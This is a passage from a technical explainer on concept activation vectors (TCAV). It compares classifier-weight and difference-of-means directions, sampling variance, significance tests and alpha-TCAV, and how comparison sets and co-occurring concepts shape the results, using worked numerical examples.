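The classifier in step 3 tests whether an analyst can read the concept from the layer, and the sensitivities in step 5 measure whether the output depends on it. A concept can be readable from the layer without affecting the output. For example, a layer might have one unit that responds to stripes and another that responds to grass, with a zebra logit equal to three times the stripe unit. A classifier can detect grass perfectly from the second unit, which gives the CAV (0, 1). But the gradient of the logit is (3, 0), so the sensitivity to grass is zero.

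A high TCAV score doesn't show that the vector represents a concept, either. In the same layer, the arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) has a sensitivity of 1.8 for every image, so its TCAV score is 1.

*Concept activation vectors* treats high classifier accuracy as a possible sign that the network has encoded the concept, but only accuracy on new images is informative. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts it tested. This was expected because the activation space had far more dimensions than there were examples. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 120 points, even if their labels are random. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on new images and found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects became more accurate in higher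 layers.

To test whether TCAV scores reflect how much a network relies on a concept, Kim et al. built a dataset for which they could roughly establish the right answer. It contained photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption naming the class written in the image. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words, then measured accuracy on images without captions. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on these images. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the relative importance of picture and caption varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

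This is good evidence that the score can track dependence, although a caption and a whole photograph are much easier to tell apart than, say, stripes and zigzags. Work on language models now often tests both properties. *From Stories to Features* (2026), for example, tests whether its 1,036 concept vectors can both detect their concepts and steer the model towards them.

### Classifier weights or a difference of means

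Kim and colleagues use a classifier's weights as the concept direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) calls this a filter-based CAV and proposes a pattern-based CAV instead. "Filter" here means the classifier's weights, not a convolutional filter. The classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, while the pattern-based method predicts the activations from the label.

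Let tᵢ be 1 if image i shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let aᵢ be its activations. A filter-based CAV predicts the label from the activations. With ridge regression, one of several suitable classifiers, it is the vector w that minimises

Σ (tᵢ − w · aᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Support vector machines (SVMs), the usual choice, measure the errors differently but also look for weights that separate the two sets.

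A pattern-based CAV predicts the activations from the label. It is the vector h that minimises

Σ |aᵢ − tᵢh − b|²,

where b is now a vector too. The solution is the covariance between activations and label, divided by the variance of the label. For yes-or-no labels this becomes very simple. The best prediction for images without the concept is their average activation, and the best prediction for images with it is theirs, so

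h = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it.

Researchers often use the same difference-of-means formula to study language models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts its examples by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones before subtracting the means, because it studies what the model treats as valid.

### Why the weights include a unit that ignores the concept

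The difference between the two vectors comes from noise that several units share. Take a layer of two units in which stripes raise the average activation of unit 1 by 1 and leave unit 2 alone. The means differ by d = (1, 0), which is the pattern-based CAV. Both units also respond to brightness, which varies from photograph to photograph in the same way in both sets. Within each set, the covariance matrix of the activations is

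Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Each unit has a variance of 1. The 0.8 means that a photograph with an unusually high activation in one unit usually has a high activation in the other.

The direction that best separates the two sets, known as Fisher's discriminant, is Σ⁻¹d. Here

Σ⁻¹ = (1 / 0.36) · [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]],

so Σ⁻¹d is proportional to (1, −0.8). Its angle to the difference of means is arctan(0.8), or about 39 degrees.

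The negative weight on unit 2 helps the classifier correct for brightness. For example, a new photograph might have activations of (1, 1.2), measured relative to the average of the comparison photographs. Unit 1 alone suggests stripes, but unit 2 is also high, so the photograph is probably just bright. Its score, 1 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.04, is close to the comparison average of 0. Subtracting 0.8 times unit 2 leaves the gap between the two sets' means at 1 but cuts the variance from 1 to 0.36. If the noise is normally distributed and the sets are equally large, accuracy rises from 69 to 80 per cent.

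These weights are misleading as a description of how stripes affect the layer. Adding stripes to a photograph raises unit 1 and leaves unit 2 unchanged, but moving the activations along (1, −0.8) also lowers unit 2. Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is (0.5, 1). The sensitivity is then 0.5 along the difference of means, but about −0.23 along the classifier's direction, scaled to length one. The filter-based CAV therefore gives the wrong sign, and if the gradient is similar for every zebra, the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

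Pahde and colleagues prove that shared noise of this kind makes the directions found by both logistic regression and SVMs deviate from the concept's own direction. In their small simulation, using a model whose output was built not to depend on the concept, the pattern-based CAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle of the noise, while the filter-based CAV gave a sensitivity that changed with the angle.

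Units measured on different scales cause a second problem. Suppose a concept raises two units by 1 each, with equal and unrelated noise, so that both methods return the direction (1, 1). If the network stores the first unit at ten times the scale, the difference of means correctly becomes (10, 1). The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression become (0.1, 1), because a smaller weight on a larger activation has the same effect on the prediction. Rescaling the activations beforehand reduces this problem, but according to Pahde and colleagues, analysts commonly skip that step.

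### Experiments with inserted concepts

To find out how much this matters in real networks, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images. They added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a skin-lesion photograph dataset, and brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays from one age group in a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so a network could recognise the class only by that part.

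They could then compare two versions of each image, one with the concept, x⁺, and one without it, x⁻. They call the difference in activations, a(x⁺) − a(x⁻), the true concept direction, and they measured its average cosine similarity to each CAV. The pattern-based CAV was significantly closer to the true concept direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets. The filter-based CAV was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Most filter-based CAVs were more than 90 per cent accurate on new images of the birds, so high accuracy does not guarantee that a CAV is close to the true concept direction.

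However, this yardstick favours the difference of means. The average of the paired differences is

mean of [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)] = mean of a(x⁺) − mean of a(x⁻),

and the right-hand side is the pattern-based CAV for those same images. If an analyst computed the CAV from the pairs, it would match the average reference by definition. With different images in the two sets the match isn't automatic, so the result does show that the difference of means holds up without pairs. But in the two-unit example, the best possible detector of stripes would still be 39 degrees off. The reference is a reasonable standard for what happens to the activations when someone adds the concept, which is the change that TCAV is supposed to imitate. It is the wrong standard for detecting the concept.

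The effects on TCAV scores are harder to interpret. The network must use the class-defining part of each bird, so the score should be far from 0.5, which indicates no influence. Pahde and colleagues report the distance |TCAV − 0.5|, which reached its maximum of 0.5 with pattern-based CAVs on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 and was lower with filter-based ones. A vector pointing the wrong way would also reach this maximum, because scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5.

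On ResNet18, every method reached the maximum score. The researchers attribute this to poorly localised concepts, but a simpler explanation may be the layer they used. If they took the activations at the end of the last block, only averaging and a weighted sum remain before the logit, so any vector, even a random one, would score exactly 0 or 1.

Model correction is a fairer test because it can be judged by accuracy. The networks learn to associate the timestamp and the brightness with one class, so both act as shortcuts. To remove a shortcut, Pahde and colleagues trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared concept sensitivity, which discourages dependence on the CAV's direction. They then inserted the shortcut into every test image and measured accuracy. Each row of the table compares the pattern-based CAV with the best of four filter-based ones, which favours the filter-based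 CAVs.

| Network | Shortcut | No correction | Best filter-based | Pattern-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 67% | 72% | 73% |
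| Vision transformer | Brightness | 38% | 62% | 61% |

The pattern-based CAV is at least as good in seven of the eight rows, but the gap is large only for VGG16 with the timestamp, and is five points or less elsewhere. For sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the skin images, the two kinds differ by at most one point. Correcting VGG16 for brightness with a filter-based direction from an SVM lowered its accuracy on clean X-rays from 78 to 69 per cent, while the pattern-based correction left it at 78.

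Even with a better direction, concept vectors are not necessarily the best way to correct a network. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods on small, heavily biased datasets. The most consistent improvement came from retraining the network on altered images, a method that uses no concept vector.

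### FastCAV

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, arrived at nearly the same formula because they wanted speed. Their vector points from the average of all the images, m, to the average of the concept images:

v ∝ (1/n) Σ (a(x) − m), summed over the n concept images.

Since m lies on the line between the two means, v has the same direction as the difference of means. FastCAV is therefore a pattern-based CAV scaled to length one when the labels are yes-or-no.

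It was 46 times faster than an SVM on average, and up to 64 times. For a late layer of RegNetY with about a million activations, computing one vector took 6 seconds instead of 312. At that rate, the 500 repetitions that Kim and colleagues recommend would take 51 minutes instead of 43 hours. The researchers also used the extra speed to compute texture CAVs after every epoch of a ResNet50's training, and the CAVs became more accurate as the network improved.

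Schmalwasser and colleagues present FastCAV as a replacement for the SVM because the results agree, whereas Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means because its direction differs from the SVM's. Both descriptions are consistent with the average cosine similarity between the two vectors, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across seven networks. That is very high for spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where unrelated vectors have a similarity near zero, but it corresponds to angles of about 26 to 36 degrees, not far from the 39 degrees that reversed the sign in the two-unit example. As a rough comparison, *From Stories to Features* found that the vectors for warmth and empathy in a language model were only 19 degrees apart, and that the two could still be distinguished reliably.

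The two methods agree because an SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of the examples nearest the boundary, and with so many dimensions and so few examples, most of the images lie there. In a late layer of ResNet50, 77 per cent of the concept images and 98 per cent of the random ones lay at the boundary. Concept examples count as positive in the sum and comparison examples as negative, so if all the images had equal weight, the sum would point exactly along the difference of means.

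Having few examples also limits how much a classifier can gain by cancelling noise. We knew the covariance matrix in the two-unit case, but normally it has to be estimated from the examples. For a layer of 100,352 activations it has about five billion distinct entries, and Schmalwasser and colleagues had 120 images for each CAV. Fisher's discriminant was less accurate than FastCAV on seven of the eight networks they tested. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, was more accurate on six, but only by one to four percentage points.

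Some individual vectors were much less accurate than these averages. In one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM detected a concept with 95 per cent accuracy and FastCAV with 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. The two methods' accuracy differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8 per cent of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases.

### Which direction to use

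A classifier is better for detecting a concept, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge. Its advantage is small with only a few dozen examples, so it makes sense to try both methods and compare them on new images. The difference of means is better for changing activations or predicting the effect of a change. It is therefore also the better choice for TCAV, whose concept sensitivity describes the effect of a small hypothetical change, even though Kim and colleagues compute it with a classifier's weights.

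This recommendation assumes that the two sets of images differ, on average, only in the concept. Suppose one unit responds to stripes and another to grass, each with a value of 0 or 1 plus independent noise of variance 0.04. Grass appears in 80 per cent of the striped photographs and 20 per cent of the others. The means then differ by (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees from the stripe unit's direction. Fisher's discriminant is proportional to (25, 3), only 7 degrees from it, because the stripe unit predicts the label much more reliably. So although variation common to both sets distorts the classifier's direction, an average difference in something other than the concept distorts the difference of means, sometimes by more.

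For either method, Delzer and Bender recommend drawing all the examples, with and without the concept, from the same class. If most of the timestamps are on melanomas, comparing timestamped images with all other skin images produces a direction that mixes "timestamp" with "melanoma". Comparing melanomas with and without a timestamp largely avoids this.

Sometimes no single direction can represent a concept. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for black stripes on white, −1 for white stripes on black, and 0 for plain surfaces. With equal numbers of both kinds of stripes, the difference between the mean activations for striped and plain images is zero, and no single threshold separates the two groups. Pahde and colleagues mention concept activation regions as an alternative. These were proposed by Crabbé and van der Schaar in 2022 and represent a concept as a region of activation space instead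 of a direction. In this example, the region could be all activations above 0.5 or below −0.5, which would include both kinds of stripes. But there is no longer one vector to add to every image's activation, because the direction into the region depends on the initial activation.

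## How random sampling changes concept vectors and their scores

Two analysts who study the same network with the same striped photographs will usually compute different CAVs, because each draws a different random set of comparison photographs. Suppose the striped photographs have average activations of (1, 0.5) in a layer of two units. One analyst's comparison photographs average (0.3, 0.4) and the other's (0.3, 0.6), so their CAVs, computed as differences of means, are (0.7, 0.1) and (0.7, −0.1). If the gradient of the zebra logit is (0.1, 1) for every zebra photograph, the concept sensitivity is always 0.17 for the first analyst and −0.03 for the second, so the first reports a TCAV score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

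In an early study of the problem, *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) computed CAVs for a cat's tail in VGG16 and used each vector to retrieve cat images from a test set. Over 50 random seeds, the share of cats retrieved ranged from 18 to 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. To reduce this variation, they averaged the vectors from ten classifiers and altered every image slightly to make the network more confident of its predicted class. The standard deviation fell to 6 points and average retrieval rose from 52 to 81 per cent. The study doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, and the second is questionable because making the network more confident that a picture shows a cat may turn a vector for "tail" partly into a vector for "cat", which would retrieve more cats without describing tails any better.

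### Five hundred runs and a t-test

Each of the 500 repetitions that Kim and colleagues recommend uses new comparison examples, and a two-sided t-test then checks the resulting TCAV scores. The test statistic is

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √500).

If t is far enough from zero, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the true score is 0.5 and keeps the concept. In GoogLeNet, this test ruled out some CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras.

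With 500 runs, even a trivial effect passes the significance test. A mean score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives t = 4.5, which is highly significant. A more serious flaw is that all the runs share the same concept examples, so the test can't detect whether the result is an accident of which examples the analyst chose.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. A "concept" made of 50 random photographs is compared with 500 fresh draws of 50 random photographs, using the difference of means. Every image in the class is again assumed to have the same gradient. By chance, the mean of the "concept" photographs will differ a little from the average photograph. If it lies one standard error above that average in the direction of the gradient, which is unremarkable, it will also lie above the comparison mean in 84 per cent of the runs, giving a mean score of 0.84 and a t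 of about 21. In this model, roughly 90 per cent of such meaningless concepts would pass at the usual 5 per cent level, even after the correction for two hypotheses that Kim and colleagues apply.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, chose pairs of concept and class that ought to be unrelated, such as colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. In GoogLeNet, the t-test found a significant effect for these pairs in every layer they tried. They proposed a permutation test instead, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, computes a vector from each shuffled set, and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as far from neutral as the real one. Because each shuffle changes which images represent the concept, the test accounts for chance variation in that choice, which the t-test misses.

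Pfau and colleagues also changed the score. Their method, RCAV, moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and measures the change in the class probability, whereas TCAV uses only the gradient. The table shows how often each combination detected an effect of texture on shark classification, before any correction for testing several layers.

| Test | TCAV score | RCAV score |
|---|---|---|
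| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

After correction, RCAV with the permutation test found no effects for either pair. Pfau and colleagues count every effect as a false positive, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses texture to recognise sharks, so some of the 60 per cent could be genuine.

A more recent version of the t-test replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with the scores of CAVs trained only on random images. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use this version in *Explaining Explainability* and find that the random scores usually average close to 0.5 anyway. The test still compares two averages, so a concept set that is unusual by chance can pass it.

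Even a sound significance test would not show that a vector represents its concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for clinical signs, using 70 images per sign and 30 random comparison sets. The classifiers behind these CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, yet the scores for irregular signs were high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. The researchers concluded that these scores were not meaningful, but a reader would not have suspected this from the scores alone.

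### How fast the vector settles

An analyst can reduce the noise by drawing more comparison examples, instead of testing a score afterwards. Wenkmann and Garreau work out how quickly this reduces the noise. They keep the concept examples fixed and draw N comparison examples at random, because concept examples take a lot of work to label and random images are easy to get. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50 examples. They measure the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws.

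For the difference of means, the answer takes one line. The concept average never changes, so all the variation comes from the average of N independent comparison examples:

variability = (sum of the variances of the units) / N.

If a layer has two units, each with a variance of 1, the variability of the vector is 0.04 with 50 comparison examples and 0.01 with 200. The typical error is the square root of the variability, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the error, from 0.2 to 0.1.

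For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the same 1/N law holds as N becomes very large. They make four assumptions:

- The comparison examples surround the average concept example, so that a fair share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
- Extreme activations are rare enough for certain averages to be finite.
- As comparison examples come to outnumber concept examples, the classifier's baseline odds of answering "concept" shrink in proportion to 1/N.
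- The classifier's weights approach a fixed vector.

Under these assumptions, √N times the difference between the weights and that fixed vector approaches a normal distribution. Much of the result depends on the last assumption, which presupposes that the CAV converges. The theorem adds how fast it converges. The researchers prove similar results for SVMs.

Experiments then tested the law on four kinds of data. The image tests used ResNet-50 and three other classifiers, with stripes, zigzags and dots as concepts. For tables, a small network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the concepts were "male" and "female". The text tests used film reviews, two language models and lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. The multimodal tests used CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which handle images and text together. Fifty CAVs were computed from separate draws for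 each N between 10 and 300, and the whole procedure was repeated ten times.

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variability falls roughly as 1/N throughout, where N is the number of comparison examples. Their fitted curves, of the form a/N + b, suggest that how closely variability follows this law depends heavily on the estimator. If the law held exactly, going from 10 to 300 comparison examples would divide the variability by 30. The table gives the corresponding factors calculated from their curves for one layer of each network.

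| Estimator | ResNet-50, images | BERT, text |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21 | 30 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 4 |
| SVM | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The difference of means follows the law closely. The SVM, which the original TCAV software uses by default, hardly benefits from the extra examples in this range. Its variability may still fall at much larger N, since the theorem concerns the limit, but an analyst with 300 comparison images can't count on that. In an experiment on the tabular data, stronger regularisation made logistic-regression CAVs more stable, while the classifier's random initialisation made almost no difference.

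The law also leaves out variation in the concept examples. If another team collects its own striped photographs, the concept average changes too. *α-TCAV* treats both the concept and comparison sets as random samples and shows that, for the difference of means, the variance due to n concept examples falls only as 1/n, however many comparison examples the analyst adds. With 50 concept examples in the two-unit layer, a variability of 0.04 remains even with a million comparison images. Consistent with this, Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets made the vectors more stable.

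### Why the score can stay unstable

For a given image, the variance of the concept sensitivity also falls as 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score does not necessarily fall at this rate, because the score uses only the signs of the sensitivities.

If every image in a class has the same gradient and the true sensitivity to the concept is zero, each run's estimated sensitivity is equally likely to be a little above or a little below zero. All the images fall on the same side, so the run scores 1 or 0. A larger N brings the estimate closer to zero but doesn't change the odds, so the variance of the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for any N. This is the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have. Averaging ten independent runs reduces it to 0.025.

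Real classes contain a mixture of images. Suppose that, out of 100 images, 20 have zero sensitivity (Wenkmann and Garreau call these borderline points) and the other 80 have clearly positive or negative sensitivity. If the 20 changed sign independently, their effects would mostly cancel, and the variance of the score would be 0.0005. But they all depend on the same CAV, so if their gradients are also alike, they change sign together. The score then jumps by 0.2, and its variance is 0.01.

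The instability persists at every sample size only if the true sensitivity is exactly zero, which must be rare in a trained network. If the effect is weak but real, the instability eventually disappears as comparison examples are added. For example, suppose the true sensitivity is 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation that a single comparison example contributes to the sensitivity. The probability that a run gives the correct sign is then 69 per cent with 25 examples, 84 per cent with 100 and 98 per cent with 400.

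Wenkmann and Garreau report that in most of their settings the variance of the score stayed about constant as N grew, and they attribute this largely to borderline points. Their fitted curves again differ between estimators. In one layer of BERT, increasing N from 10 to 300 reduced the variance of the score from 0.056 to 0.024 with logistic regression, but from 0.045 to 0.0015 with the difference of means. If borderline points alone kept the variance high with logistic regression, they should have affected the difference of means as well, unless the two methods settle on quite different vectors. The logistic-regression vectors were still unstable at N = 300, which probably explains part of why the variance stayed high.

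### Several small runs or one large one

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means, with all the comparison examples in one large sample, when an analyst needs a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a network. For a stable TCAV score, they instead recommend dividing the examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. The variance of the average score kept falling as they divided 2,000 random images into more and more subsets.

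Averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s, as they argue, but each run then has fewer examples, which makes its vector noisier and moves the expected score towards 0.5. For the weak concept with a true sensitivity of 0.1σ and 400 comparison examples, a single run has an expected score of 0.98 and a variance of 0.022. Averaging ten runs of 40 examples gives an expected score of 0.74 and a variance of 0.019. The variance barely falls, and a concept that raises the logit for every image now appears to do so for only about three quarters of them.

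This is the main objection in *α-TCAV*, published in May 2026 by Schnoor and colleagues. They compute one CAV from the whole sample and change the way the score counts. Kim and colleagues had already mentioned that a different score could take the size of the sensitivities into account. α-TCAV replaces each yes-or-no vote with a value between 0 and 1:

α-TCAV = average of Φ(α · S(x)) over the images x of the class.

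Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An image with a sensitivity near zero therefore counts as about 0.5. The parameter α sets the steepness of the curve. As α grows, the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score, and as α approaches zero, every image counts as 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two values of α from a simple model. For a given image, they assume that the estimated sensitivity follows a normal distribution around its true value with variance σ²/N. The first choice imitates the average of s separate runs:

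α* = (1/σ) · √(N / (s − 1)).

Under the model, it has the same expected score as the s runs and never a larger variance. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third lower. The second choice is

α† = √N / σ,

which divides each sensitivity by its standard error. If the analyst has no prior opinion about the sensitivity, the result is the probability that its true value is positive.

For example, let σ = 1 and N = 100, so the standard error is 0.1, and suppose an image has an estimated sensitivity of 0.05. TCAV counts it as 1. With α† = 10, it counts as Φ(0.5) = 0.69. With α* = 5, the value for five runs, it counts as Φ(0.25) = 0.60. A sensitivity of 0.3 would count as 1, 0.999 and 0.93 respectively.

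The next table gives the model's results for a class whose images all have the same gradient, with 400 comparison examples. The weak concept has a true sensitivity of 0.1σ. The neutral concept has an expected score of 0.5 in every row.

| Score | Neutral concept: variance | Weak concept: expected score | Weak concept: variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TCAV run | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Ten TCAV runs of 40, averaged | 0.025 | 0.74 | 0.019 |
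| α-TCAV with α* for ten runs | 0.016 | 0.74 | 0.011 |
| α-TCAV with α† | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Under these assumptions, α* is better than averaging because it gives the same expected score with less noise and needs only one vector. Like averaging, it also pulls scores towards 0.5. With α†, the score for the weak concept stays close to that of a single run, and the variance for the neutral concept falls by two thirds.

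However, neither choice of α makes the variance for a neutral concept disappear as N grows. Both values of α increase with √N, so the curve gets steeper at the same rate as the estimate gets more precise. With a fixed α, the instability would disappear as N grows, because each sensitivity and its contribution to the score would converge. But the score would then depend on an arbitrary scale and would no longer be a probability.

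The noise σ also differs from image to image because the gradients differ. Schnoor and colleagues therefore estimate the covariance of the CAV once and use it to calculate a separate standard error for each image. When the CAV is a difference of means, the analyst only needs to multiply each example's activations by the image's gradient and measure how much the results vary within the concept set and within the comparison set.

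They also prove that α* keeps its advantage over averaging for the score of a whole class, even though all the class's images share one CAV. The proof requires normally distributed vectors, a known covariance, and a full-sample CAV that equals the average of the vectors from the separate runs. The difference of means meets the last condition when the runs are of equal size, but an SVM generally doesn't, so the guarantee doesn't cover the original TCAV procedure.

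Schnoor and colleagues used photographs of birds with labelled attributes and a ResNet-18 with a newly trained final part. They tested ten attributes on ten species with 40, 160 and 400 examples, drawing each sample 250 times, and compared α-TCAV with the average of five runs. As predicted, α* closely matched the average score and had the lowest variance of the four methods, while ordinary TCAV had the highest. The variance of the class scores fell with N for every method, including ordinary TCAV, so permanently unstable scores were not typical here. An analyst who only wants to know which attributes matter most would have reached nearly the same ranking with the older methods.

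To check the probabilities, the researchers computed a reference sensitivity for each image from a much larger set of examples, in two ways. For one reference vector, they pooled all birds with and without the attribute. For the other, they compared birds within each species and then averaged over species, so that differences between species would not affect the result. They scored each method by the squared difference between its probability and the sign of the reference sensitivity. α† did best against the pooled reference, which resembles the way the CAVs were made. The more cautious α* was generally better against the species-balanced reference. A probability of 0.95 from α† therefore means that a larger sample of the same kind would probably give a positive sensitivity, which can be true even if the vector partly reflects the species instead of the attribute.

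## How layer, examples and position change what a concept vector means

Adding comparison examples makes a concept vector more precise, as Wenkmann and Garreau showed, but doesn't change the vector it converges to. That vector depends on the kind of photographs used, where in the frame the concept appears and which layer the activations come from. It may also depend on the random seed used to train the network.

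### Stripes compared with what?

Take a layer in which unit 1 responds to stripes and unit 2 to any repeating pattern, with these average activations:

| Photographs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dotted | 0 | 1 |

The difference of means is (1, 0.8) if the analyst compares stripes with random photographs, and (1, 0) if the analyst compares them with dots. These directions are 39 degrees apart. Suppose the gradient of the "leopard" logit is (−0.5, 1) for every photograph of a leopard, so a patterned coat raises the logit but stripes in particular lower it. The sensitivity is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 along the first vector and −0.5 along the second, which gives TCAV scores of 1 and 0.

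Each score correctly answers a different question. Turning a plain surface into a striped one makes "leopard" more likely, because stripes are at least a pattern, but turning dots into stripes makes it less likely. The question "do stripes matter for leopards?" could refer to either change, so the reported result has to include the comparison set.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the average pattern-based CAV over repeated draws of examples equals the mean activation of the concept population minus that of the comparison population. They describe the usual choice of comparison examples as rather arbitrary.

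In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues replaced the random comparison images for a melanoma network with images that experts had labelled as lacking the clinical sign. The concept vectors' accuracy rose from little better than guessing to between 60 and 75 per cent, but vectors with opposite meanings were now often more similar to each other than to any other vector. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others.

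The researchers suspect the shared comparison set and conclude that the vectors don't represent the concepts on their labels. But the vectors may be similar because both include the change from adding vessels. Let p be the change in activations when vessels become visible, and q the further change that makes them irregular (−q makes them regular). Compared with lesions without vessels, irregular vessels give p + q and regular ones p − q. If p is larger than q, these two vectors have a positive similarity, even though each correctly describes adding that kind of vessel. A dermatologist who wants to know whether irregularity matters should instead subtract the regular examples from the irregular ones, which gives 2q because p cancels out.

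### The same concept from two collections

A concept vector also depends on the example images used to compute it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Keeping the network and layer the same, they computed vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from the Pascal dataset.

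Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Some of this difference may be sampling noise, because Ramaswamy's team used logistic regression.

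The collections also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A "bed" vector from Pascal could therefore partly represent the person or animal and still detect beds in Pascal very well.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images that resemble the network's training data, and they offer a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the concept images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7 per cent of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal. It matched 89.3 per cent in a separate test on bird photographs, where the images closely resembled the training data. Analysts can run this check before computing any concept vectors,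 and a low match rate suggests that the images resemble the training data poorly.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder for a linear classifier to recognise than bathrooms. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by first recognising these objects.

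### Concepts that occur together

A vector for one concept is entangled with another concept if images of the second also score higher along it than images without the second. To study this with a known right answer, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of artificial images. Each contains four shapes with a colour and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". They trained small convolutional networks on three versions:

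| Version | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All combinations are equally likely | No positive similarity |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red | Small and positive |
| 3 | Red and triangle always occur together | Almost that of two "red" vectors |

For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers in version 1. In version 2, red did too, although colour isn't part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. The researchers conclude that the network probably doesn't use red and that the high score for red is misleading.

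The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In version 2 every red shape is a triangle, so a network could identify red triangles by their colour and the others by their outline without making a mistake. The high score for red would then be correct. Researchers could test this by showing the network striped red squares, which never occur in that version. If the network calls them striped triangles, it uses colour.

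In Elements, vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and green, also had negative similarities. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network builds "not green" into its representation of red. But subtracting the comparison mean would produce negative similarities even in a network that doesn't do this. If each of three equally common colours had its own unit, red images would average (1, 0, 0) and random ones (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the red vector would be (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Its cosine similarity with the green vector, (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), would be −0.5. With six colours the similarity would be −0.2, and the researchers did find weaker negative similarities in the version of Elements with more colours.

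In photographs, entanglement can come from the way people collect examples. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the vectors most similar to "sidewalk" were those for bicycles, roads and hedges. Many of the hedges in the example set stood beside a path or road. The paper therefore recommends checking, before interpreting any scores, whether related concepts have the expected similarities.

### ICON: dividing the credit

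Checking can reveal that concepts are entangled but cannot separate them. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate correlated concepts by analysing them all together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome the network predicts.

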